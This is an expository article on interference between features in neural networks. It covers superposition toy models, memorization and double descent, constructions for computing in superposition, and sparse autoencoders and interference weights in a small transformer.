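# Interference between neural network features after 2022: memorization, computation in superposition and sparse autoencoders

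## What interference is, and how it entered the study of memorization

At each layer, a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers. These numbers are the layer's activations, and each position in the list is a neuron. Interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks have learned, usually describe the activations in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as text being in French or a picture containing a dog's snout. Researchers usually assume that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. If a feature is present, the activations contain some multiple of its direction, and if several are present, the multiples add up. To read off a feature, researchers take the dot product of the activations with a fixed vector, often the feature's own direction.

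A layer with d neurons has room for only d directions at right angles to each other, and networks seem to represent far more features than that. One hint is the polysemantic neuron, which responds to several unrelated features. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network gets the extra features in by letting their directions overlap. The price is interference. The dot product that reads one feature also picks up a share of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. (This tangle is a large part of why researchers later built sparse autoencoders, which try to pull the features apart again.)

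Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample in which two features are at right angles to each other but rotated 45° from the neuron axes. Both neurons respond to both features, yet the features don't interfere, because interference depends on the angle between them. In machine learning, "interference" can also mean that training on one task overwrites what the network had learned for another. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) studies this separate problem.

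### The 2022 toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks in which every feature is known in advance. The input x is a list of n invented features, each of them usually zero and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix W squeezes the n numbers down to d, with d smaller than n, and the same matrix transposed expands them again:

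x' = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Training adjusts W and the constants b, called biases, to bring the output x' closer to the input x. Column i of W is the direction of feature i, so the entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is the dot product of the directions of features i and j. Each diagonal entry scales a feature's contribution to its own output, and the off-diagonal entries are the interference.

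Without the ReLU, this network does best by keeping the d most important features at right angles and dropping the others. With the ReLU, a negative overlap causes no error when only one feature is active, because the ReLU sets the resulting negative output to zero. A slightly negative bias lets the ReLU remove small positive overlaps too. Elhage and colleagues found that when features were sparse, with only a few active on any one input, the trained networks stored extra features in regular shapes: opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons.

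The pentagon has five features in two dimensions, with unit-length directions spaced 72° apart. Neighbours overlap by cos 72° = 0.309, and features two steps apart overlap by cos 144° = −0.809. In this example, every bias is −0.309 and an active feature has the value 1.

| Active features | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 | Reading of 4 | Reading of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 alone | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
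| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one feature active, the bias exactly cancels the leak onto its neighbours. It also reduces the active feature's output from 1 to 0.69, though a trained network recovers most of that loss by making the vectors slightly longer. In the last row, features 1 and 3 are active, but their interference with each other, together with the bias, brings both below zero, so their outputs are zero. Feature 2 is absent but receives 0.309 from each of them, which is more than the bias removes, so the network outputs only feature 2.

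How much that matters depends on how often it happens. If each of the five features is active 5% of the time, independently of the rest, then two or more are active together on about 2.3% of inputs, and the bad case of exactly two non-neighbours occurs on about 1.1%. If each is active half the time, 81% of inputs have at least two active features, and the arrangement is useless. Shi and colleagues give the same argument for two on-or-off features that share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. If each appears with probability p, dropping one of them causes one error with probability p, while sharing causes an error on both features with probability p². Sharing therefore produces fewer errors on average whenever p is below one half, and far fewer when the features are rare.

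Real layers have thousands of dimensions, so the overlaps there can be much smaller. Two random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, which is 0.03 for d = 1,000. Choosing the directions carefully can't reduce the largest overlap much below this once features vastly outnumber dimensions. However, Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI safety* that the number of directions that fit with every overlap under some fixed limit grows exponentially with d. Small overlaps do add up, and k other active features in random directions give a typical error of √(k/d). These counts also apply only to storage, and the limit on how much a layer can compute with overlapping features is far lower. The size of the overlaps also seems to affect a model's loss. The square of 1/√d is 1/d, and in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) the loss of a toy model with heavy overlap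 fell in inverse proportion to its width, in quantitative agreement with language models.

### Training examples as features

The 2022 experiments used an unlimited supply of fresh data, so the networks had nothing to memorize. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) gave the same model a limited training set. They had language models in mind, which can recite passages word for word. A crude lookup table, with one neuron for each memorized passage, would quickly use up the neurons. Superposition seemed to require fewer neurons, and memorized passages seemed ideal for it because a text that matches one passage doesn't match another. Their detectors therefore never fire together, so the case in the bottom row of the table above never occurs.

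Their inputs had 10,000 features, each zero with probability 0.999, so about ten were active in a typical example. They scaled every example to length one and passed it through a hidden layer with two dimensions. Then they varied T, the number of training examples.

For small T the feature directions looked like a mess. The order appeared when they plotted the training examples instead, each at the point hᵢ = WXᵢ to which the network compresses example Xᵢ. Those points formed a regular polygon with T corners. The network had given each training example a direction of its own, which one can call a data-point feature. To follow this as T changed, Henighan and colleagues took a 2022 measure of how much of a dimension each feature gets and applied it to examples:

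D(Xᵢ) = ‖hᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ĥᵢ · hⱼ)²

Here ĥᵢ is hᵢ rescaled to length one, and the sum runs over all training examples, including i. An example with a dimension to itself scores 1. If T examples lie at the corners of a regular polygon, each scores 2/T, which matches the measured scores for small datasets.

The network can arrange examples in a polygon because they rarely share features. Two examples with ten active features each, out of 10,000, have one in common only about one time in a hundred, so the examples in a small set are almost all at right angles to one another in the input space. Each example can then play the role that a single feature played in 2022. The network processes one example at a time, so no two are ever active together. The only error left is the leak onto neighbouring corners, which the biases can remove for any number of corners. But the margin between a corner and its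 neighbour, 1 − cos(360°/T) for T corners, shrinks from 0.69 at five corners to 0.02 at thirty, and the network has to compensate with longer vectors. With unlimited numerical precision, it could store any number of right-angled examples this way.

With thousands of examples, each feature appeared repeatedly and in different combinations. Instead, the networks now stored five of the 10,000 features in a pentagon and mostly ignored the rest. These features are general, so they also work on examples the networks have never seen. The generalization is limited, though, because five features carry only about 0.05% of the squared length of an average input.

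Between the two regimes, the test loss (the error on fresh examples) rose before it fell. This pattern, called double descent, is surprising because more data should help. It often occurs when some training labels are wrong, but here the target is the input itself, so there are no wrong labels. Henighan and colleagues attribute it to compression, since 10,000 features can't pass through two numbers intact and the unavoidable error acts like label noise. Every input has length one, so a network that outputs only zeros has a loss of exactly 1. The loss peaked at about 1.01, so the networks there did slightly worse than outputting zeros, presumably because a fresh example that shares a feature or two with memorized examples triggers a partial reconstruction of them. The peak also appeared with more than two hidden dimensions, and sometimes a larger network did worse than a smaller one on the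 same data.

### Replications, and a correction

Two outside researchers repeated the work, and their comments appear alongside the paper. Adam Jermyn found the same three regimes, but at different dataset sizes. The memorizing regime ended at about 100 examples instead of 700, general features appeared at 20,000 instead of 5,000, and the test loss in between reached as high as 5,000, compared with 1.01 in the original. Nobody found the cause of these differences. Marius Hobbhahn still saw double descent with a tenth as many features and lower sparsity, with other loss functions, and with an extra ReLU between the layers. These results support the existence of the transition but not its exact location or height.

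Jermyn also asked what determines when general features appear. Of two explanations, the one that fitted much better was that a network needs several examples of each feature, in different combinations, before it can tell the features apart. Across very different levels of sparsity, general features appeared once the training set contained each one roughly ten times, although the pattern was less clean with more hidden dimensions. The other explanation was that memorization runs out of room because weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, stops the vectors from growing. A stronger penalty should then have made general features appear with less training data, but it didn't.

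The messy results at intermediate dataset sizes were a concern because overlapping directions might not have explained them. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023), Jermyn, Olah and Henighan reported that the mess was largely a failure of training, since two-dimensional problems of this kind are hard to optimize. When they tried a range of learning rates, the memorizing solution had the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples, where the general solution abruptly overtook it. Within the memorizing range, above about 1,000 examples, the inputs share too many features for exact storage, so the network stores clusters of related examples instead.

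I think this correction changes more than the middle. "Roughly ten times" is where those particular training runs stopped finding the memorizing solution. It can't be where general features become the best fit to the training data, because at 500,000 examples each feature has appeared about 500 times.

### Does it carry over to real networks?

Henighan and colleagues raised this question themselves but did not answer it. They had chosen a setup to show the effect in its most extreme form. It had two hidden dimensions, independent features and training examples nearly at right angles, and none of these conditions holds for real text.

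The closest later evidence from language models is behavioural. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of transformers, the standard architecture for language models, with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters. They measured how much of a text a model had memorized by how much further the text could be compressed with that model than with a good general model. Their models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. On real text, memorization grew until that capacity was full and then gave way to general patterns, and double descent began where the dataset outgrew the capacity. The order of events matches the toy model. But Morris and colleagues measured bits and didn't look for directions, so their result doesn't show whether the models store memorized text as directions.

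Image generators show a similar sequence. In *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026), models trained on small datasets copied their training images. As the datasets grew, the models produced "spurious" patterns and then new images. Larger models made this transition at larger training set sizes.

Large language models in ordinary use are probably far from the double descent bump. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) placed them mostly outside the range where double descent occurs, and *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that studies of how language models improve with scale generally don't show it. This is unsurprising given Morris and colleagues' capacity estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 3.6 gigabytes, and they cite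 a model of that size trained on about seven terabytes of text.

Such a model can still memorize what it sees often. In another experiment, Jermyn trained the toy model on 30,000 examples, enough for it to learn general features, and repeated one item five times. The network stored four general features and the repeated item as the five corners of a pentagon. If language models do something similar, memorized passages share space with general features and can take room from them.

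Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, applied the geometric measure to ordinary networks by computing the dimensionality of training examples in networks trained on either correct or shuffled labels. A network can fit shuffled labels only by memorizing them, so a good measure of memorization should distinguish the two cases, but this one didn't. Göring and colleagues note that there is no standard way to adapt the measure to such networks, so the adaptation may be at fault. The claim that memorized examples get their own directions still rests mainly on toy models.

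## Computing with overlapping features: where errors arise and how they are contained

The toy models of 2022 and 2023 mostly store and reconstruct features. A working network also has to combine features, for example to detect that a text is both in French and about cooking. If the features overlap, the result contains errors from that overlap, and the next layer computes with them. Computation in superposition means computing more functions of overlapping features than there are neurons, within a tolerated error. How much a network can compute this way depends on how well it keeps the errors from building up.

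### Reading a feature accurately enough to use it

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) studied how one layer of ReLU neurons can compute the AND of every pair of features. The input has m features, each either 0 or 1, with at most s active at once. The AND of a pair is 1 if both features are active and 0 otherwise. The obvious solution gives each pair its own neuron, which computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), but 1,000 features would then need 499,500 neurons.

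The answers don't need neurons of their own, as long as a later layer could read each of them with a dot product. Hänni and colleagues call features f₁, …, fₘ ε-linearly represented in the activations a(x) if each has a read-off vector rₖ such that

|rₖ · a(x) − fₖ(x)| < ε for every input x.

The read-off may also include a constant. The ε standard is stricter than that of the 2022 toy model, which passed its readings through a ReLU and minimized the average squared error. The ReLU removes negative errors like those in the pentagon, but this takes one ReLU neuron per feature, and a layer with more features than neurons doesn't have enough. The average squared error can also be low despite rare large errors, which the ε standard rules out.

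Many experiments on trained networks use a much weaker standard and test only whether some threshold separates inputs that have a feature from those that lack it. Hänni and colleagues show why this isn't enough for further computation. Inputs can lie arbitrarily close to the threshold on both sides, and a layer of ReLU neurons can't change its output abruptly enough to tell them apart reliably. In such cases no single layer, however wide, makes the AND of two features separable. If the readout error ε is small, the readings cluster near 0 and 1, and the next layer can use the gap between them.

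### Computing every pairwise AND

In the construction of Hänni and colleagues, each neuron reads a random subset of the features. With m features and d neurons, each feature belongs to a given neuron's subset with probability p = log²m/√d. The weights on the subset are 1, all other weights are 0, and every neuron has a bias of −1. A neuron's output is therefore one less than the number of active features in its subset, or zero if there are none. To read "A and B", one averages the outputs of the neurons whose subsets contain both. The expected number of such neurons is dp² = log⁴m.

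If A and B are the only active features, each shared neuron outputs 1, so their average is also 1. If A is active but B is not, a shared neuron outputs zero unless its subset includes another active feature. Each other active feature is in the subset with probability p, so the false reading is about p times the number of such features. If neither A nor B is active, a shared neuron needs two other active features to fire, so the error is smaller, of order p². Because p shrinks as d grows, a wide enough layer brings every error below ε. The required width grows as a power of log m, far more slowly than the number of pairs.

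This result applies to very wide layers. With m = d and natural logarithms, the formula gives an impossible probability, above 1, for all layers narrower than about 5,500 neurons except the tiniest. With a million features and a million neurons, p is still 0.19. If A and four features other than B are active, the reading for "A and B" then averages 0.76 when it should be 0. The logarithms are in the formula so that the proof can guarantee that every pair shares plenty of neurons, and a smaller p would work better at realistic sizes. With 10,000 features and 10,000 neurons, p = 0.055 gives each pair about 30 shared neurons and an average error of 0.22 when the same number of features are active.

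The subsets don't have to be designed. Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide layer with random weights and no biases also ε-linearly represents every pairwise AND. The read-off for "A and B" adds the activations of the neurons on which the two features have weights of the same sign and subtracts those of the neurons on which the signs differ. A linear probe, which is a read-off vector fitted to labelled examples, may therefore find a combination of features that is readable by accident and that the network never uses.

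### When the inputs overlap too

So far each input feature has had its own dimension. In a deep network, the inputs come from an earlier layer where they already overlap, so every reading carries an error of about 1/√d. A neuron that reads n features accumulates a total error of about √(n/d). Once n approaches d, this error is about as large as the signal, and the neuron fires when it shouldn't.

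That determines how many inputs the layer can handle. With m inputs and d neurons, and ignoring logarithmic factors, each neuron in the construction reads about m/√d features, and this number reaches d when m = d^(3/2). Handling m overlapping inputs therefore takes about m^(2/3) neurons, so 10,000 neurons could handle roughly a million features. The paper's abstract, error-correction result and theorem on deep networks all give m^(2/3). Another theorem in the paper gives √m, but its proof appears to contain a mix-up between the number of inputs and the number of outputs.

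Each layer passes its errors to the next, so over many layers the errors could grow exponentially. Hänni and colleagues therefore put an error-correction layer after each computing layer. It assigns each feature a new random set of about √(d/s) neurons and writes +1 or −1 to each of them if the feature is active. It then rounds every neuron's value to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2, using a staircase function made of several ReLUs. If the accumulated error at a neuron is below 1/3, rounding removes it completely. The new sets overlap a little, which creates a new error of about √(s/d), but its size doesn't depend on the size of the old error.

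A network about m^(2/3) neurons wide can imitate a logic circuit m features wide and many steps deep by alternating the two kinds of layer, with two layers for each step. The rounding works only because the features are 0 or 1. A network can't round away the error in a continuous quantity, such as an angle, unless it restricts that quantity to a fixed set of values.

### How much a layer can compute

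*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that a better design could not handle many more features. Suppose a network design can compute any list of M pairwise ANDs, given the right weights. Different lists need different weights, so the weights must hold about M log M bits to distinguish the lists. A layer of n neurons has about n² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, n must be at least about √(M log M), so n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features. A similar bound holds even if the network may make mistakes on some inputs.

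The number of features a layer can compute therefore grows roughly as the square of its width, while the number it can store grows exponentially. For n = 10,000 neurons, n²/log n is about ten million, ignoring constant factors.

Adler and Shavit also nearly matched their bound with a construction that needs about √M · log M neurons and makes no errors, provided that only a fixed small number of features are active. How it treats an input depends on how many outputs that input affects. When an input affects only a few outputs, the network copies it to a small group of neurons for each of those outputs and computes the AND there. These groups overlap, as the features do. They point out that the first AND construction can have logarithmic width without contradicting their bound, because its inputs and outputs are not in superposition.

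### Larger circuits over many layers

In 2024, Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, proposed a way to compress many small neural networks of any kind into one large network. It concluded that how many fit depends on their total number of weights, not their number of neurons. The error calculation was wrong for networks with several layers, where the errors would have grown out of control. A correction in June 2025 changed the construction but reached a similar conclusion.

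Let D be the width of the large network and d, from here on, the width of each small network, or "circuit". There are T circuits, of which at most z are active on any one input, and together they have more neurons than the large network (Td > D). The construction copies each circuit neuron onto several neurons in the large network, placing the copies so that neurons from two different circuits share at most one of these neurons.

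An active circuit leaks into other circuits through the neurons they share. This embedding overlap error has a typical size of √(zd/D), which is tolerable in itself, but it leaves small values in circuits that should be inactive. The next layer applies those circuits' weights to the stray values and feeds some of the result back into the active circuits. This propagation error first appears in the second layer and soon becomes the largest error, because it comes from all T circuits and not only from the z active ones. Noise can also switch a ReLU on or off at the wrong time, but the estimates for the other two errors already account for this.

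Without suppression, the noise would grow by a factor of about √(Td/D) per layer, which is more than 1 whenever there is superposition. The construction suppresses it using the flat part of the ReLU. Neurons that serve only inactive circuits receive inputs below zero, so a little noise leaves their output at exactly zero. Noise can then spread only through the small fraction of neurons that an active circuit is using. Under these conditions, the network can compute about D²/(z²d²) circuits, ignoring logarithmic factors. This agrees with Adler and Shavit's limit, since a circuit with d neurons per layer has about d² weights per layer, and all the circuits together can't have more weights than the network.

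The correction was then tested with hand-set weights. The large network had D = 1,000 neurons per layer and contained 557 circuits with d = 4, or 2,228 circuit neurons in all. Each circuit rotated its own two-dimensional vector by a fixed angle at every layer, but only when an on-off signal was 1. A plain rotation does not shrink small errors, so without the signal an inactive circuit would never return to zero. Two of the four neurons in each circuit carried the signal and reset it to 0 or 1 at each layer, as long as the signal's error was below 0.25.

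An error of 1 in the rotated vector is no better than guessing the average. With one circuit active at a time, the average error stayed below 1 for four of the five rotations, but the worst error among the 557 circuits did so for only two. With two active circuits, the worst error stayed below 1 for only one rotation, and with three it was already at least 1 after the first. The squared error grew faster and faster from layer to layer, rather than steadily as the theory had predicted, because the noise became strong enough to switch on neurons that should have stayed off, and these let in more noise.

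One of the researchers says the theory works when T(d/D)² is below 0.004. For this network, that means at most 250 circuits, which together have 1,000 neurons. The large network has the same number, so there is no superposition left. Wider networks should do better. If the same threshold held at D = 10,000, the network could fit 25,000 circuits, which together would have ten times as many neurons as the network, but nobody has tested this.

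### Does training find such solutions?

These constructions show what weights can compute, but training may find different ones. An early toy model, called compressed computation, seemed to be a trained network that computes in superposition. It had 50 ReLU neurons and learned to apply the ReLU function to each of 100 sparse inputs. A network that computed 50 of the functions perfectly and ignored the rest would have an average squared error of 0.083 per active feature. The trained network had an error of about 0.06 and handled all 100 features about equally well.

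*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025) traced this advantage to a side effect of the setup. The model had a second path that carried the inputs around the neurons through overlapping random directions, which mixed a little of each input into the other outputs. The neurons could lower the loss by correcting this mixing. The advantage disappeared without mixing and grew as mixing increased, as long as the amount stayed small. When the researchers moved a network trained with mixing to the task without it, the error rose to the level of the simple solution or higher.

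The choice of loss also mattered, so the result from that model didn't settle the question. A 2026 experiment removed the second path and trained the network on the fourth power of the error instead of its square. The fourth power penalizes large errors heavily, so the network no longer did better by ignoring half the features. This time, the network computed all 100 functions about equally well. Each feature activated a different combination of five to seven of the 50 neurons, much like the random subsets in the AND construction. Moving one feature's activity onto another feature's neurons switched the output to the other feature. The network's outputs were also all somewhat too small, which reduced the leak onto inactive features.

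For the AND task itself, training found a different solution. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a layer of 1,000 neurons to compute all 4,950 pairwise ANDs of 100 inputs, three of which were active at a time. Instead of reading small subsets, every neuron read every input. Its weights took only two values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. For any two inputs A and B, the neurons then fall into four groups, according to whether the weights on A and B are positive or negative. With a bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs, they respond as follows:

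| Active inputs | Both weights positive | Only A's positive | Only B's positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A alone | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B alone | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the two outer columns, subtracting the two inner ones and multiplying the result by four gives 0 in the first three rows and 1 in the last, which is the AND. Other active inputs add noise to these values, but averaging over the many neurons in each group removes much of it. Training produced this dense solution even when there were enough neurons for each pair to have its own.

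Newgas argues that the dense solution has smaller errors than the sparse construction when few inputs are active, because it averages over more neurons. Weight decay also favours spreading a computation across neurons. However, the error argument compares growth rates in wide layers. At the size of this experiment, the formula for p gives 0.67, so the sparse construction would also be fairly dense.

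The more important difference may be that this network has clean inputs and only one computing layer. The propagation error can't arise there, so there is no pressure to confine each computation to a few neurons. In preliminary experiments, a researcher who worked on the rotation test also found dense solutions in single-layer networks. When the researcher added noise to imitate the inputs of a later layer, the circuits connected to fewer neurons. If that result holds up, single-layer toy models are a poor guide to how deep networks contain interference.

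There is little evidence on whether large trained networks correct errors. Hänni and colleagues point to follow-up work on GPT-2 small, an early language model, that found plateaus around its activations, which are regions where small changes to the activations barely affect the output. Rounding would produce plateaus, but so would any other mechanism that makes a network insensitive to small changes. Hänni and colleagues call the evidence weak.

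## Sparse autoencoders: separating overlapping features, and the interference left in the weights

A network can tolerate interference if it keeps the errors small. Researchers trying to read its features have a harder problem, because they start with only the activations and don't know the features' directions or how many there are. Even if they knew the directions, taking the dot product of the activations with each one would mislead them, because interference would give thousands of absent features nonzero readings.

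Sparsity helps separate overlapping features, as the pentagon of five features in two dimensions shows. Suppose features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1. Their sum is the same vector that feature 2 would produce alone at strength 0.62, so the vector isn't enough to tell which features are active. But if each feature is active 5% of the time, feature 2 is active alone 19 times as often as features 1 and 3 are active as a pair, so feature 2 is the better guess. With more dimensions, exact coincidences like this become rare, and the explanation with the fewest active features is usually right.

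Dictionary learning applies this principle to many activation vectors at once. It constructs a large set of directions, called the dictionary, and each vector is meant to be close to a sum of a few of them. Finding the sum with the fewest directions is computationally intractable in general, so practical methods approximate it.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The approximation that became popular is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, chose it partly because it can handle billions of examples. They also worried that a stronger method might find features the model can't access. An SAE resembles an ordinary network layer, so it should be about as able as the model to separate features.

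For each dictionary entry i, the encoder computes an activity from the activation vector x:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

The vector eᵢ reads the entry, and b is a constant vector that the decoder later adds back. If the bias cᵢ is negative, it acts as a threshold, so small readings caused by interference become zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activations from the entries that remain:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

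Each dᵢ is a direction of length one. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term favours accurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes every active entry, so the SAE learns to use few of them. The length of dᵢ is fixed because the SAE could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the activities and lengthening the directions. The reading vector eᵢ can differ from dᵢ, so an entry can read its feature along a direction that reduces interference from a neighbouring feature.

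Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. The dictionary entries were much easier to interpret than the neurons, one of which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Cunningham and colleagues developed the method independently and published it the same year in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

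Bricken and colleagues had first tried to train models without superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a single on-off neuron and four features that never occur together, each of which predicts a different next word. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the model predicts A's word perfectly but must guess among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of about 0.82. If it fires for A or B, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even without superposition.

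The penalty on activity also weakens the correct entries. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, kept an SAE's choice of active entries but readjusted their strengths for the best fit, and the strengths rose by 22.5% on average. A later design, the TopK SAE, has no penalty and keeps only the k largest activities. In the same test, its average strength barely changed.

Hänni and colleagues used their theory of computation in superposition to recommend that an SAE have about d² dictionary entries for a layer of width d, to match the number of features the layer can compute. Early SAEs were smaller. The largest that Bricken and colleagues tried on a 512-neuron layer had 131,072 entries, half of d².

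They also suggest replacing the ReLU with a function that removes only small errors. A ReLU with a negative bias subtracts a threshold from every reading and discards all negative readings, however large. If networks keep every feature ε-linearly readable, the errors lie between −ε and ε, so a better function would set readings in that range to zero and leave the rest unchanged. Hänni and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from 2024 that a one-sided version of this function outperforms the ReLU, and the Anthropic transcoders described below use such a function.

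### Entries that match a feature but never respond to it

The main part of Bal's study tests whether an entry that points in a feature's direction responds to that feature. Bal used a toy model like the one from 2022, with 32 features and eight dimensions, which learned to represent 22 of the features and dropped the other ten. Bal trained a good TopK SAE (k = 4) and a deliberately poor one (k = 13) on the model's activations, each with 128 entries. Bal matched each feature to the entry with the most similar direction, ignoring the sign, then activated each feature alone and checked whether removing its entry changed the output.

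In the good SAE, each of the 22 features matched an entry with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, where 1 means the same direction. Two features had similarities above 0.999 but never activated their entries in 500 samples, so removing those entries had no effect. This happened because toy models form pairs of features that point in opposite directions. Features 1 and 8, for example, were such a pair and shared one entry. The ReLU passes only positive readings, so the entry always responded to feature 1 and never to feature 8.

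Such an entry can still have causal effects. Removing it had a large and specific effect on feature 1. When Bal manually set it to a negative value, feature 8's output rose by 310 times the average change in the other outputs. A monitor using this entry would not detect feature 8, but a researcher could still use the entry to turn feature 8 on.

The audit also tested only the best match for each feature, so it may have missed another entry that represents feature 8 well. An SAE can add only positive amounts of its entries, so it must rebuild feature 8 from other entries or rebuild it badly. With the two-sided function that Hänni and colleagues proposed, the shared entry could instead take negative values for feature 8.

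Bal's headline figure is that up to 77% of matched features in the poor SAE had inert entries, but this counts all 22 pairs, including poor matches. In a re-run restricted to similarities of at least 0.90, 3 of 18 matched features in the poor SAE and 2 of 22 in the good one had inert entries, and opposite pairs explained all five. Bal also used 83 concepts to audit a published SAE for GPT-2 small. Only seven concepts had a match, even at a lower similarity threshold of 0.5. One of the seven matched entries never fired, but seven matches are too few to estimate a rate.

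### Why perfect features would not be enough

An SAE describes the activations at one point in a network, but not how the network computes the next ones. In a transformer, the neurons are in a block called the MLP (multilayer perceptron). A transcoder reads the MLP's input, as an SAE would, but its decoder predicts the MLP's output. Each transcoder feature therefore has a vector that reads from the network and a direction that writes to it. Shi and colleagues report that published comparisons disagree on whether transcoders or SAEs give the better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are really single neurons, but also found some that combine several polysemantic neurons into a cleaner detector for the word "red".

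Layers of a transformer communicate through the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output. The direct connection between two features is the dot product of the first one's writing direction with the second one's reading vector. Researchers call this a virtual weight, because the network doesn't store it anywhere. In a residual stream of width 256, two sets of 4,096 features have about 16.8 million virtual weights between them, but the vectors that determine these weights contain only about 2.1 million numbers, so the weights can't all vary independently. This is true even if researchers have identified every feature perfectly.

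In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Chris Olah explained that if a network needs a connection from feature A to feature B, some of it also appears between features C and D, in proportion to the overlap of A with C multiplied by the overlap of B with D. For example, if C overlaps with A by 0.3, C gets a connection to B about 0.3 times as strong as A's, whether or not it is useful, unless other connections cancel it. Olah notes that these side effects can occasionally help.

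*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) uses the 2022 toy model to study this. They put 100 features into 20 dimensions, with each feature active 2% of the time, and treated the matrix WᵀW as virtual weights from inputs to outputs. The network's task is to copy each feature, so the ideal matrix has 100 ones on the diagonal and 9,900 zeros elsewhere. When they trained two copies from different random starts, the useful weights were positive in both, but the remaining weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the second. An earlier comparison of two real language models had shown a similar pattern.

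They proposed two definitions of interference weights:

1. The interference is the difference between the observed weights and the ideal weights, meaning those the model would have if training could set every connection freely.
2. A weight is interference if removing it does not raise the loss, so it is either irrelevant or harmful.

The two definitions can give different results. If a connection should have a strength of 1 but has only 0.8, the missing 0.2 is interference under the first definition, while the whole weight is useful under the second. Both take a lot of computation to apply, because a dictionary of 10 million features has 100 trillion possible pairs and a researcher would have to optimize or test every one.

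Discarding small weights doesn't reliably remove interference, though it would take little compute. In a second toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated task, useful and useless weights overlapped in size. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, reproduced this model with one change and trained a mask to choose which weights to keep. With some of the interference removed, the loss fell below that of the complete network, so some of these weights had together been raising it.

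Interference weights still affect what a network does. One hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that fool a network. Olah and colleagues think alignment research can probably ignore interference weights, but they aren't fully convinced.

### Interference weights in a trained transformer

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for such weights in a real language model with one layer, a residual stream of width 256, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and kept the transcoder's remaining error as a separate correction. Then they multiplied out every connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs, including those that pass through attention, which gave about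 331 million virtual weights.

In the word ACETYLCHOLINE, for example, the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" to the outputs leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make predictions worse. The model still predicts "E" because its three paths to the output each give their highest score to a different wrong token, but all give "E" a fairly high score. A flawed dictionary can't explain the weight to "utions", since both ends of the connection are ordinary tokens.

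Turner and colleagues measured two properties of each weight. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities. For a weight w that leads directly to output token j, they estimate it as

½ w² × the average of s²pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

where s is the activity of the source and pⱼ is the probability of token j. A large weight can have almost no effectiveness if its target is never plausible when its source is active. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN".

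Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed. It is positive for useful weights and negative for harmful ones, so it corresponds to the second definition above. Measuring it takes far more computation, because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others. Turner and colleagues therefore measured it for only a random sample of 7,765 weights, using a billion tokens.

A weight's size was an unreliable guide to whether it was helpful. A feature for Chinese text had sensible connections among its largest weights, but a feature for the ends of French and other European words had its largest weights to Arabic-script tokens. Effectiveness was a better guide because the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, though helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the range.

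Turner and colleagues then removed weights, starting with the least effective. They measured the loss in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms. A rise of 0.01 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 1% less probability.

| Weights removed | Weights left | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 |

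With 99% removed, the virtual weights were about as numerous as the original parameters, but the model was much worse.

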